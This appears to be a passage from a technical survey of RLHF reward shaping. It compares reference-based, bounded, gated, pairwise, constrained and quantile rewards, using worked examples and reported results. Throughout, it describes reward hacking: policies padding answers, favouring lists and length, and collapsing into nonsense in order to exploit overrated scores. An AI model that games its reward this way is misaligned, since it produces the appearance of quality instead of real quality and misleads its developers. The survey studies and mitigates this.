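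The gains could have several other explanations, one of which involves PPO's critic. A learned critic already reduces noise without biasing the update, as *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) notes, but it needs time to learn which prompts tend to get high scores. Stored reference scores supply that information from the first step. A single answer is a noisy guide to a prompt's usual score, so more stored answers should help more. The results on summaries fit this, with a lead over PPO of 3 points with one stored answer per prompt, 15 with three and 28 with five. Harmlessness showed no such trend.

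Another possible source is a change in the size of the rewards. Standard PPO code divided rewards by their running standard deviation. Shen and colleagues found that this slowed learning and that removing it helped, but they don't make clear whether the PPO runs they compared with also dropped it. They then multiplied the contrastive reward by

λ = average raw reward / average contrastive reward,

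with both averages taken over the training run. This factor changes the objective, because it enlarges the reward but not the KL penalty. In the running example, suppose the policy's average score has risen from 0.65 to 1.0. The average contrastive reward is then 0.35 and λ is 2.9, so the KL penalty counts about a third as much as before. If the reward model had given every answer 10 points more, which changes none of its preferences, λ would be 31. Early in training, the average contrastive reward is close to zero, so λ can become very large, and it can even turn negative and reward the worst answers.

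With GRPO, a contrastive reward would make no difference, because subtracting the group mean cancels the reference answer's score. With PPO, the benefit depended on the test. On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model scored 6.90 with contrastive rewards and 6.88 without. In another test, attempts to provoke dangerous answers succeeded 4.3% of the time with contrastive rewards and 11.6% with ordinary PPO.

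### The log-sigmoid transformation

Another method from 2024 starts from a definition of success. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, call an answer "good" if a labeller would prefer it to the reference answer. They want the trained policy to produce the starting model's answers, reweighted by how likely each is to be good:

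π(y) ∝ π0(y) · P(y is good)^(1/β).

With reward u, the best policy under the usual objective is proportional to π0(y) · exp(u(y)/β). The two formulas agree if u is log P(y is good). That probability is σ(d), so the reward must be log σ(d).

At β = 1, this amounts to sampling answers from the starting model and keeping only those that a labeller prefers to the reference. In the running example, 9% of the kept answers are complete, 84% are partial and 7% are bad. Most are partial because the starting model writes so many partial answers, and the labeller keeps half of them because they tie with the reference.

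The main advantage of the log-sigmoid is that it gives little extra reward for improving answers that are already very good. Suppose one answer beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. Their raw scores differ by 2.3 points, so with β = 1, training on the raw score multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by about ten. With the log-sigmoid, the factor is 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. Wang and colleagues argue that people would hardly notice the difference between two such answers, and that a reward model probably can't measure it reliably.

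The reward rises almost linearly with an answer's score below the reference and soon levels off above it, so the choice of reference determines the score beyond which further improvement earns little extra reward. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each prompt from the starting model and used an estimate of the 85th percentile of the answers' scores as the reference. In the running example, the 85th percentile is 1.5, the score of a partial answer, because only the top 5% of answers are complete. For harmlessness, they used variations on "I can't answer that" as reference answers.

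The researchers trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with PPO on Anthropic's HH data, using several strengths of KL penalty. The transformed reward gave higher win rates than the raw score at every distance from the starting model, as judged by both a larger reward model and a prompted language model. Among policies equally far from the starting model, those trained with the transformed reward gave fewer answers with very low scores and fewer with very high ones. The transformed reward also reduced two shortcuts that the raw score encouraged: formatting answers as lists and telling the user to see a doctor, lawyer or therapist.

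Wang and colleagues also tried each half of the method alone. Subtracting the reference score without the log-sigmoid left the results unchanged, as theory predicts, which suggests that the gains from contrastive rewards don't come from subtraction itself. Applying the log-sigmoid to the raw score made the results worse. Without a reference, the zero point was arbitrary, so the reward could level off before an answer was any good.

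#### Adding rewards so that every requirement counts

The logarithm is also useful when several reward models judge different qualities. If their judgements are independent for a given answer, the probability that the answer is good in every respect is the product of the separate probabilities. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so adding the transformed rewards trains the policy to give answers that are good in every respect (a logical AND).

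Wang and colleagues compare two answers. The first beats its reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The second does so 45% of the time on one quality and 99% on the other. Both have the same total raw score, so training on the raw reward favours neither. With transformed rewards and β = 1, training favours the balanced answer by a factor of 1.8.

The log-sigmoid sum would also help with the phone question if one reward model judged the backup instructions and another judged the restore instructions. Suppose a partial answer beats the reference 99% of the time on backup and 5% of the time on restore, while a complete answer beats it 70% of the time on each. The raw scores favour the complete answer by a factor of only 1.04, but the log-sigmoid scores favour it by a factor of about 10. The sum therefore avoids much of the trouble with summed checklists, but only if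 someone trains a reward model that gives a low score when half the answer is missing.

In experiments that combined helpfulness and harmlessness, the transformed sum beat the best weighted sum of raw scores. It did so even when training had changed the policy too little for much reward hacking, and in best-of-N sampling, which involves no training. Wang and colleagues therefore attribute that part of the gain to the logical AND.

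### Preference As Reward

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses σ(d) without the logarithm. Its method, Preference As Reward (PAR), samples one or more reference answers from the starting model and averages σ(d) over them. The reward is the average probability, according to the reward model, that a labeller would prefer the new answer to a reference.

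"Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF" argues that a reward should be bounded, and that it should rise fastest at the start of training and then level off. Its reward is σ(d), where σ is the sigmoid function and d is the reward model's score for the policy's answer minus its score for the reference. At first the policy's answers score about as well as the references, so d is near zero, where σ is steepest. The paper also compares σ(d) with the verdicts of DeepSeek-V3, a language model that acted as judge. The two agreed fairly well until σ(d) reached about 0.8, a lead of 1.4 points over the reference. Beyond that, answers with higher scores won less often.

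Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, with PPO on about 33,000 prompts. The table shows how often, after adjusting for length, the judge preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions. For the last column, the researchers picked the version from each method's training run that had the highest win rate on a separate test set.

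| Reward | End of training | Best version during training |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Raw score from a merger of five reward models | 60.7% | 70.0% |
| Raw score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| log σ(d), 85th-percentile reference | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| σ(d) (PAR) | 70.8% | 69.4% |

With the raw score, the policy collapsed. Asked for slides about chip design in aerospace and defence, it wrote florid nonsense about "celestial gardens". PAR kept its quality to the end, and in a run twice as long it held up while the two next-best methods declined. But it didn't produce a better model than the others did at their best, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge. Its benefit is that developers have more time to stop training before the policy gets worse. They also concede that hacking is ultimately unavoidable if training runs long enough. (The abstract claims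 a lead of at least five percentage points over competing methods, but the lead over the rescaled score is 3.8 points, or 4.4 without the length adjustment.)

In this test, log σ(d) led to reward hacking, which seems to contradict the 2024 experiments, although the win rate fell far less than with the raw score. Three points above the reference, log σ(d) and σ(d) have almost the same slope (0.047 and 0.045), so the flattening can't explain why their results differed. The choice of reference can explain at least part of the difference, because the 85th percentile is higher than the score of a typical sampled answer, so the log-sigmoid reward keeps rising to higher scores before it levels off. The log-sigmoid reward also has no lower limit, and Fu and colleagues argue that extreme rewards make the critic's predictions unstable.

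Part of PAR's success may come from shrinking the reward relative to the KL penalty rather than from the shape of its curve. The penalty in these runs had a weight of only 0.005, so it did little to restrain a policy trained on the raw score. In a separate test, raising the weight from 0.01 to 0.1 reduced hacking. Rescaling by the minimum and maximum also shrinks the reward relative to the penalty, and it did almost as well as PAR after one pass through the data, even though the rescaled reward is a linear function of the raw score at any given moment.

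The theory behind PAR doesn't settle this either. One theorem limits how much total rewards can vary, but the limit becomes infinite at the setting used in the experiments, where later rewards count as much as immediate ones. Another shows that σ(d) gives the least noisy update among rewards that average to σ(d) for each answer, so using a probability as the reward is less noisy than flipping a coin with that probability. It doesn't compare σ(d) with d or log σ(d).

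#### Does this still matter with GRPO?

GRPO and its variants have since become a standard part of training, according to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026). The paper still uses a preference reward model as the main reward for open-ended tasks. In a short comparison using GRPO, Fu and colleagues saw no reward hacking, even with the raw score. PAR did slightly better late in training, while linear rescaling made no difference because GRPO cancels it out.

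They suggest that GRPO was stable because it has no critic. Dividing by the group's standard deviation may also have helped, since it limits how much one overrated answer can gain. In their groups of five, no answer's advantage can exceed 2, however high its score. This limit applies within each group, so a policy can still drift towards overrated answers over many groups. A run on one small model with one dataset can't show how likely that is.

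### A reward that requires progress

PAR and the log-sigmoid give partial credit to an answer that only matches the reference. *RECIPE* (Seminara, Furnari and Torresani, 2026) gives positive reward only if an answer improves on the reference by a minimum amount. Its policy takes the beginning of an instructional video and a goal, such as fixing a flat tyre, and writes the remaining steps.

No program can check such a plan, so RECIPE compares it with captions from 1.2 million instructional videos. An alignment score A, between 0 and 1, measures how closely a sequence of steps matches the most similar captions. The steps already carried out have a score of their own, A(history), which serves as the reference. Without it, a policy could score well by repeating those steps in other words. The method measures progress as a share of the room left for improvement:

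ρ = (A(history and plan) − A(history)) / (1 − A(history)).

If ρ is at least 0.10, the plan earns its full alignment score. Otherwise it earns 2(ρ − 0.10), with a floor of −1.

Suppose the history scores 0.60. A plan that raises the score to 0.64 just passes and earns 0.64. A plan that reaches 0.63 earns −0.05, and one that adds nothing earns −0.20. Unlike max(0, d), this reward separates poor plans from worse ones, so the policy can still learn from a group in which every plan fails.

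For the phone question, a reward of the same shape could give 0.8 to the complete answer, which passes the gate, −0.2 to the partial answer, which adds nothing, and −1 to the bad answer. The complete answer's probability then rises from the start, at 0.0023, and the bad answer's falls. Partial answers become more common for a while, but complete answers start to catch up once they are 0.4 times as common as bad ones. With the raw score, they have to be 2.5 times as common.

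The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO, and a larger language model graded the plans against reference plans. The table shows what happened to the 3-billion-parameter model when they removed parts of the reward:

| Reward used in training | Accuracy on familiar datasets | Accuracy on new datasets |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 31.4% | 23.1% |
| Full RECIPE reward | 39.2% | 39.4% |
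| Without the gate | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Without the history's score | 33.4% | 30.8% |
| Without dividing by the room for improvement | 30.9% | 33.7% |

The gate added about four to five points. A history score shared by the whole group would cancel out in GRPO, but here it also determines which plans pass the gate.

A gate makes training sensitive to small errors near the threshold. Suppose four plans reach alignment scores of 0.70, 0.64, 0.63 and 0.60. GRPO gives the second an advantage of +0.92 and the third −0.80, although their scores differ by only 0.01, which could easily be noise. The researchers saw no instability from the jump. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) derives a hard threshold as the best reward in its theoretical setting, but recommends a sigmoid in practice because a hard threshold gives many different answers the same reward, and small changes near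 the threshold can flip it.

A gate also can't correct a poor measure of progress. In one test, a person installing a bicycle wheel was tightening a bolt, and the only step left was to secure the wheel. The plan from the model trained with RECIPE was to take the wheel off the frame and grease the bearings. It scored 2 out of 30, while the original model's plan scored 10.

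## Which answer should serve as the reference?

A reward for beating a reference answer can only guide training while some of the policy's answers beat the reference and others don't. The policy soon beats a weak reference every time, and it may never beat a very strong one. Developers can avoid both problems by taking the reference from the policy's own latest answers, but then a win doesn't show that an answer is good.

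### How often a fixed reference is useful

Suppose developers choose one of three fixed references for the phone question. A bad answer from the starting model scores −1.0, a partial answer scores 1.5, and an expert's answer scores 2.5, half a point above the usual complete answer. Scores for the policy's answers vary around the usual score for their kind with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each answer gets a reward of 1 if it scores higher than the reference and 0 otherwise.

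The table shows how many groups of eight answers contain both wins and losses. GRPO can learn only from these groups. The stuck policy's answers are 2% complete, 97% partial and 1% bad, while the improved policy's are 90% complete and 10% partial.

| Reference | Starting policy | Stuck policy | Improved policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answer (−1.0) | 79% | 4% | 0% |
| Partial answer (1.5) | 96% | 99% | 82% |
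| Expert's answer (2.5) | 16% | 18% | 71% |

The bad answer is a useful reference only at the start of training. The expert's answer becomes useful later, because the policy rarely beats it until most of the policy's own answers are complete.

The partial answer looks best overall, but the policy doesn't always learn much from a group with both wins and losses. When the policy is stuck, only 3% of the answers that beat the partial reference are complete. The rest are partial answers that happened to score above average. Of the few answers that beat the expert's, 13% are complete.

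With a smoother reward such as σ(d), a higher-scoring answer always earns more, but a weak reference shrinks the difference. At the answers' usual scores, the complete answer earns 0.12 more than the partial one when the reference is partial, and only 0.03 more when the reference is bad.

### Choosing references by hand

*Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trained a companion chatbot to reply with empathy, using references of middling quality. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote replies and rated them from 1 to 5, and the researchers used those rated 3. During training, a judge model compared each of the policy's replies with the reference and rewarded only the better ones. Before training, the researchers let the policy try each prompt several times and dropped the prompts on which it reliably beat the reference. This removed references that were too weak at the start, but not those that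 became too weak as the policy improved.

The resulting model succeeded in 14 of 30 simulated conversations, while Qwen3-32B, the model it was built from, succeeded in none. Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored those conversations, so the result may partly reflect how well the model learned to produce responses that Gemini scores as empathetic.

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of references separately, using WorldPM, a reward model that gives each reply a single score. When they trained on the raw score, reward hacking began after about 3,000 samples, and replies rapidly grew longer. They then used high-scoring replies from their preference data as references and rewarded the probability of beating them. This delayed reward hacking until about 4,000 samples but didn't prevent it.

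Even the delay may not come from the references, because the second run also replaced an unlimited score with a probability between 0 and 1, and a bounded reward can slow hacking by itself. A run with a bounded reward and no reference would be needed to separate the two effects. Hacking was delayed further when the model was rewarded only for wins instead of for its probability of winning, which suggests that the shape of the reward mattered.

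WorldPM was also more accurate, choosing the preferred reply in 98.0% of test pairs, compared with 93.3% for the judge used to train Echo-N1. The judge was counted as correct only if it chose the preferred reply with the replies shown in both orders. But training was stable with that judge and unstable with WorldPM. The preferred replies in the training data were usually longer, and WorldPM had learned to rely on length.

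### Comparing answers within a group

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, considered using the best answer from one round of training as the reference for the next. They found that the policy improved so much that an old answer soon became too easy to beat. Their algorithm, Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO), instead picks a new reference from each group. For every prompt, the policy writes 16 answers and the algorithm chooses one at random. A judge compares the answers with it, writes a critique and gives both answers in each pair a score S from 0 to 10. The advantage is

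+1 if S(answer) > S(reference), and −1 otherwise.

BRPO uses this number directly, without subtracting a group mean or dividing by a standard deviation. Averaged over many groups, the reward for an answer depends on how often it beats another answer from the current policy, not on how much better it is.

This helps in the running example. Suppose the judge picks at random between two answers of the same kind. At the start, a complete answer wins 97.5% of its comparisons, a partial answer 65% and a bad answer 17.5%. Complete answers become more common from the start, whereas training on the raw scores makes them rarer. When the policy is stuck, complete answers win 99% of the time and partial answers about half the time, so the incentive to improve doesn't fade. The incentive to produce answers that the judge overrates, even slightly, doesn't fade either.

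#### When the reference is unusually good or bad

If the reference is one of the best or worst answers in its group, nearly all the others get the same result when compared with it. BRPO discards a group if its 16 advantages sum to more than 9 or less than −9. Jia and colleagues also intend this to stop the policy from copying superficial features of an unusual reference.

This filter has a large effect if the judge ranks answers consistently. The reference is then equally likely to have any rank from first to sixteenth, and its own advantage is −1 because it can't beat itself. The filter keeps only references ranked fifth to thirteenth, so it discards seven groups in 16, or 44%. In the remaining groups, the four best answers always get +1, so the policy gains nothing from writing the best answer instead of the fourth best. If the judge decided each comparison at random, the filter would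 discard only 2% of groups, so keeping more groups isn't a sign of a better judge.

#### Results on writing

The researchers trained Qwen3-32B-Base on Chinese writing tasks with BRPO and a pairwise judge, and compared it with a version trained with GRPO and a reward model that scores single answers. On their own test set, they scored the outputs with a separate reward model, which they report agreed well with people. WritingBench is a public test.

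| Training | Own test set | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 1.23 | 6.89 |
| Single-answer scores, GRPO | 2.83 | 8.87 |
| Pairwise judge, BRPO | 3.84 | 8.29 |

The GRPO policy got the highest score on WritingBench although much of its writing had become unreadable, so that score probably reflects reward hacking. Needless explanation, such as praise for how well the text met the request, made up 22% of the length of its answers on average, compared with about 4% for the BRPO policy.

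The researchers repeated the comparison starting from a fine-tuned model. Across 166 prompts, people preferred the BRPO policy's answer 28 times and the GRPO policy's 18 times, and called the other 120 a draw. That difference could easily be due to chance.

These experiments changed both the judge and the algorithm, so they don't show how much the random reference contributed. The judge was less accurate at picking the preferred text than the single-answer reward model, scoring 57.5% and 54.8% on the researchers' two writing datasets, compared with 64.7% and 62.8%. A useful further test would keep the single-answer reward model and use its scores to compare each answer with a random member of the group.

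Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, used a random reference in the same way to train a 72-billion-parameter model to continue stories. Here the pairwise judge was more accurate, agreeing with professional screenwriters on 68.3% of pairs, compared with 54.1% for a Bradley–Terry reward model. In comparisons on 300 new prompts, people preferred stories from the model trained with the pairwise judge 66.8% of the time and stories from a model trained with the Bradley–Terry scores 20.9% of the time.

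A pairwise judge with a random reference did better in both projects, although it scored answers less accurately in one and more accurately in the other, so accuracy alone can't explain both results. The written critiques or the way of comparing answers might explain them, but neither project tested the reference by itself.

#### No fixed standard

With a random reference, about half the answers earn +1 even if all of them are bad. As with a group mean, training still favours the better answers on average. But the average reward stays near zero whether the policy improves or gets worse, so developers can't use it to track progress. Jia and colleagues trained a separate reward model to track progress. Developers could also compare new answers with a fixed set of old ones, which doesn't have to be the reference used in training.

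### Adding a good answer to the group

Developers can also combine the policy's latest answers with a fixed one. In *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) add the dataset's own answer to each GRPO group before calculating the mean and standard deviation. Their method, TCER, scores text without a judge, using the probability that a fine-tuned model assigns to it. A correction favours words that fine-tuning made more likely, unless the model already assigns them a probability close to 1.

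Adding a complete answer to the group is meant to give partial answers a negative advantage. If eight partial answers each score 1.5, every advantage is normally zero. Adding a complete answer that scores 2.0 raises the mean to 1.56, so each partial answer has an advantage of −0.06 before GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

What the policy learns depends on how the update uses the added answer. If the answer only changes the baseline, the average update stays the same, apart from the effect of the standard deviation. But if training also makes the added answer more likely, the policy learns by imitation and can learn to write a complete answer even if it would never have found one by itself.

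With TCER, the added answer raises the mean only if it scores above the average of the policy's answers. The policy is learning to write text to which the fine-tuned model assigns high probability, so its answers may eventually outscore a good but unusual human answer, and adding the human answer would then lower the mean.

In the experiments, removing the added answer lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's scores on seven of nine writing measures and slightly raised the other two. The average loss was 0.7 points, and the largest was 2.9, on open-ended questions. The added answer therefore helps modestly, and removing either part of the reward itself lowered scores much more.

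### Starting with easy references

A reference can be too hard at first and useful later, as the three-reference example suggests. *Enabling Language Models to Implicitly Learn Self-Improvement* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2023) describes PIT (ImPlicit Self-ImprovemenT), an early method that changes the references during training. PIT trains a model to read a prompt and a reference answer and write an improved version of the answer.

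The PIT reward model takes two answers and directly estimates how much better the first is than the second. It learns from pairs in which people preferred answer w to answer l, and its estimates should satisfy

gap(w, l) ≥ gap(w, w) ≈ gap(l, l) ≥ gap(l, w).

The middle terms compare an answer with itself. The trained reward model assigned a negative gap between identical answers, which discouraged the policy from copying its reference.

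If the gap were one score minus another, the reference's score would cancel in the average update, even though the policy receives the reference as input. A reward model that scores both answers together can avoid this, because the value of a change may depend on what the reference already contains. For example, adding restore instructions improves an answer that lacks them more than one that already includes them.

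PIT first used answers from Anthropic's HH dataset as references. It then switched to answers from a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning, which were much better. The table shows how often PIT's version beat that stronger model's answer, minus how often it lost, according to a reward model not used in training:

| References used in training | Wins minus losses |
|---|---|
| Dataset answers only | 4.4 points |
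| Stronger model's answers only | 0.2 points |
| Dataset answers, then stronger answers | 14.0 points |

Training only on the hard references produced almost no gain. The model trained in two stages also had an extra round of reinforcement learning, so the order of the references may not explain its whole gain. But the rewards during training fit the idea that order matters, since the model that started with hard references could hardly improve on them.

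### When the reference or the judge is wrong

Suppose the reference is an expert's answer that wrongly claims a new phone restores its backup automatically, and the reward model gives it 2.0. If the reward model scores each answer separately, the mistake only makes the standard too high or too low. A judge that compares each answer with the reference could also mark down a correct answer for contradicting it. If training imitates the reference, as it might when a dataset answer joins the group, the policy learns the mistake directly. A wrong answer chosen at random from a group does less lasting harm because the next group has a different reference.

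Rewriting a reference doesn't always improve it. When Zhang and colleagues asked Gemini to rewrite replies that it had rated 4 or 5, the new versions were often less coherent or less empathetic, and some dropped to a rating of 3. The researchers then left replies with those high ratings unchanged.

#### A judge that prefers a style

No choice of reference removes a judge's preference for longer answers. If padding raises the partial answer's score by a point, to 2.5, the partial answer beats the expert's answer about half the time.

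If the judge favors longer answers, a policy rewarded only for beating a fixed reference has no incentive to add more padding once every answer wins. If the reference instead comes from the group, the incentive remains, because an answer can always gain by being longer than the others. The Writing-Zero run didn't show this growth in length, and its answers were about 30% shorter than the GRPO policy's. Its judge may have given less weight to length.

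The order of the answers can matter too. Jia and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the first of two texts about 60% of the time. They trained their own judge on every pair in both orders, which brought its average preference between the first and second text close to even.

#### Judgements that run in a circle

A judge that compares answers directly may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Scoring each answer separately can't produce such a cycle, because if A scores above B and B above C, then A also scores above C.

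A judge may prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If B is the fixed reference, training rewards A and penalises C, although the judge prefers C to A. If the reference is instead drawn at random from the policy's answers, all three earn the same on average as long as they are equally common. But if A becomes more common, C is compared with A more often and earns more. As C then becomes more common, B earns more, so the policy can keep changing without improving.

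Results for Echo-N1 show that a single scale can fit such comparisons badly even when the preferences don't form a circle. The judge preferred Echo-N1's replies to the original Qwen3-32B's 79.9% of the time, and the original's to a fine-tuned version's 64.8% of the time. If one score per model explained these results, Echo-N1 would beat the fine-tuned version about 88% of the time, but it won only 65.9%. Differences between prompts could explain part of the gap, since a model may be strong on some prompts and weak on others.

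Circular preferences would be hardest to detect if the reference were the best answer from the previous round. Starting from B, the policy would move to A, then to C, then back to B, and each round would beat the one before. Comparing every round with the same set of earlier answers would reveal that the policy had returned to where it started.

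## What can a model be trained towards instead of the highest score?

A reference answer changes how developers score an answer, but training still pushes that score as high as the KL penalty allows. Developers can also train the policy towards a different goal, such as reaching a target score or ranking well among the starting model's answers. Most of these goals limit the damage from overrated answers, but several also keep more partial answers.

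### Stopping at a target score

Training on a proxy reward usually improves answers for a while before it makes them worse. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, call the score at which quality peaks the proxy point, and train the policy to reach it and go no further. Their most successful objective is

minimise KL(π ‖ π0), subject to average of rᵢ(y) = θᵢ for every reward i,

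where θᵢ is the proxy point of reward i. Each reward has a weight that changes during training. The weight rises while the average score is below its target and falls once the score is above it. If the policy overshoots, the weight can become negative, and training then pushes the score back down.

With a single reward, the best policy has the same form as under a KL penalty, π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β), but β is set so that the average score equals the target. In the running example, a target of 1.5 gives 13% complete and 85% partial answers, while a target of 1.9 gives 80% complete and 20% partial. The target developers choose therefore determines how often the model gives a merely acceptable answer.

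Suppose that one in a million of the starting model's answers is the padded answer that doesn't work but scores 5.5. With β fixed at 0.13, the value that gave 80% complete answers, the best policy writes almost only the padded answer. With a target of 1.9, it writes 7% padded, 23% complete and 70% partial answers. The target limits the damage, but it applies only to the average, so a few overrated answers can offset the low scores of many partial ones.

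Moskovitz and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, a small early language model, which they trained to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the wording matched a real reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. They estimated true quality by averaging several other automatic measures of wording and variety. To find the proxy points, they trained policies on each reward alone and recorded the score at which quality peaked. They then fitted a surface to the results and found that the best combination of the two scores differed from the two separate peaks.

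Policies trained to hit the targets exactly, or to at least reach them while staying close to the starting model, did better than ordinary PPO. The researchers used ten preliminary runs to find PPO's best settings, as many as they used to find the proxy points. A third version, which maximised the rewards but capped them at the targets, did less well, and the researchers attributed this to unstable training. Setting the targets 10% too low made quality level off early, and setting them 10% too high brought back the decline.

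That sensitivity matters because someone has to measure true quality to find the target. Moskovitz and colleagues reduced the work by searching for the targets during a single run, with occasional quality checks, but one search ended on a combination that wasn't the best. Their measure of quality was fast and automatic. Checks by people would be slower and noisier, and a new reward model would need new targets.

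Later work has applied the idea to learned reward models. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reimplemented the method as a baseline and found that the function that bounds the weights slowed their adjustment, so a weight stayed high for too long after the policy reached its target. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) sets a threshold for a secondary quality when selecting answers. It suggests a threshold of −12 for one harmlessness reward model and proposes estimating such thresholds from GPT-4's preferences. A fixed threshold on raw scores may be strict on some prompts and lenient on others.

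The adjustable weights also raise a mathematical problem. The standard guarantees cover the average of all the policies produced during training, not the final one, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that a large model's parameters can't be averaged this way. It uses a fixed penalty that applies only while the expected cost exceeds its limit. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) instead seeks guarantees for the final policy. Its thresholds are minimum requirements for qualities such as safety, so they don't stop the main reward from climbing too far.

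### Counting rank instead of points

Another option is to ignore the size of a score and use only its rank. The quantile reward of an answer is the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher:

q(y) = P(r(y′) ≤ r(y)), where y′ is an answer drawn from π0.

If the reward model scored the complete answer at 100 instead of 2.0, the answer's quantile would stay the same, because it would still score higher than the same answers. Adding an offset to all the scores or squeezing them into a narrow range wouldn't change the quantile either. The reward model's mistakes affect the reward only when they change the order of the answers.

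Suppose scores vary slightly within each kind of answer, but every complete answer still outscores every partial one, and every partial one outscores every bad one. The average quantile is then 0.975 for complete answers, 0.65 for partial ones and 0.175 for bad ones. The gap between complete and partial answers becomes about two thirds of the gap between partial and bad ones, up from a fifth. This would make it easier for a policy-gradient method to move away from the partial answer, since complete answers would start to catch up once they were 0.73 times as common as bad ones, instead of 2.5 times as common.

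#### Training on single answers

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) uses quantiles to address the difficulty of estimating Z, the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one in the exact solution of the objective with a KL penalty. If developers knew Z, they could calculate how likely each answer should become and train the policy towards that probability directly, without sampling fresh answers. But Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's answers, and a few rare answers with very high scores dominate it. For normally distributed scores and β = 0.1, the researchers calculate that a usable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples.

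DPO avoids the problem by comparing two answers, so that Z cancels. Quantiles avoid it because they are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the original scores look like, which gives

Z = β · (exp(1/β) − 1).

The method, QRPO, then minimises the average of

(q(y) − β · log Z − β · log(π(y)/π0(y)))².

Each answer has its own fixed target. With β = 0.1, β · log Z is 0.77, so an answer becomes more likely only if it outscores 77% of the reference model's answers. A typical partial answer, at the 65th percentile, should become 0.3 times as likely as before, and a typical complete answer about eight times as likely.

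Partial answers as a group still don't become rarer. The ones that happen to score highest gain about as much probability as the others lose, and the best policy writes 39% complete and 61% partial answers. Lowering β to 0.02 raises the share of complete answers to 92%, but it also lets the policy exploit mistakes in the highest scores more.

The researchers compared QRPO with DPO and two related methods, SimPO and REBEL. SimPO learns from pairs, as DPO does, but without a reference model. REBEL learns from differences between scores. They trained 225 models with each method, and the table shows the length-adjusted win rate of each method's best model on AlpacaEval 2.0. Magpie-Air and UltraFeedback are the training datasets.

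| Method | Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 18.1% | 18.1% | 27.6% | 27.2% |
| DPO | 47.7% | 39.4% | 42.1% | 38.8% |
| SimPO | 49.2% | 47.0% | 44.0% | 38.8% |
| REBEL | 46.3% | 39.5% | 40.7% | 31.5% |
| QRPO | 50.6% | 49.8% | 44.4% | 38.8% |

QRPO did best with Llama and about as well as SimPO with Mistral. On programming problems, where the reward was the share of tests passed, QRPO reached 32.7%, compared with 30.2% for DPO and 20.9% for the starting model.

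These results are weaker evidence about fine differences in rank than they seem. For Magpie-Air, the researchers estimated each quantile from a single reference answer, so every quantile was either 0 or 1 and the reward showed only whether an answer had at least matched that reference. For UltraFeedback, they used three reference answers. Using more reference answers helped when the training answers came from the starting model.

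Matrenok and colleagues also report that policies trained with QRPO had less length bias than those trained with DPO or SimPO. REBEL had the same advantage without using quantiles, so the advantage probably comes from training on the reward model's scores instead of turning them into preferences. Some bias may remain, since the Llama model trained on UltraFeedback won 65.6% of comparisons without the length adjustment, 16 points more than with it.

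The main objection is that a high rank doesn't mean an answer is good. If the reference model writes only bad answers to a prompt, the best of them still gets a quantile of 1. And if all its answers are equally good, tiny differences in score still spread their quantiles across the full range from 0 to 1.

#### Beating the policy's own answers

The quantile is also a win rate: the chance that an answer beats or ties with a random answer from the reference model, if the higher score always wins. If labellers sometimes disagree, developers can instead use the average probability that the answer is preferred to a reference answer, as Preference As Reward does. Both methods keep comparing answers with the same reference model as the policy improves.

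Nash learning from human feedback, a proposal from 2023, replaces the fixed opponent with another policy that is also trying to win. The aim is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither can win more often by changing. Because the game is symmetrical, both can be the same policy. With a KL penalty, that policy satisfies

π(y) ∝ π0(y) · exp(P(y preferred to an answer from π)/β).

The policy appears on both sides of the formula, so training has to find a policy that is a best response to itself. The formula only needs a way to compare two answers, not a score for each one, so it still works when preferences are circular, such as when A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. If all three win by the same margin, the equilibrium without a KL penalty is to write each answer a third of the time.

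In the running example, preferences don't form a cycle. Labellers prefer the complete answer to the partial one 62% of the time, and to the bad one 95% of the time. Without a KL penalty, the model at equilibrium therefore writes only complete answers, however slightly labellers prefer them to partial ones. With β = 0.1, it writes 22% complete, 77% partial and 1% bad answers. The reward σ(d) produces the same percentages with a partial reference answer, because the opponent here still writes mostly partial answers.

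A policy at equilibrium is hard to beat according to the judge, but the judge's preferences may be wrong. If the judge prefers a padded answer to every other answer, the padded answer would take over as the complete answer does above. The equilibrium also consists of bad answers if every available answer is bad.

### Sampling from the better part of a trusted distribution

In work presented in 2016, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed an agent that deliberately doesn't choose the best option it can find. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes this agent, called a quantilizer, as picking at random from the top few per cent of a trusted distribution of actions. For a language model, the trusted distribution can be the reference model's answers. If q is the share to keep, the quantilizer writes an answer y with probability

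π0(y)/q if y is in the top q by score, and 0 otherwise.

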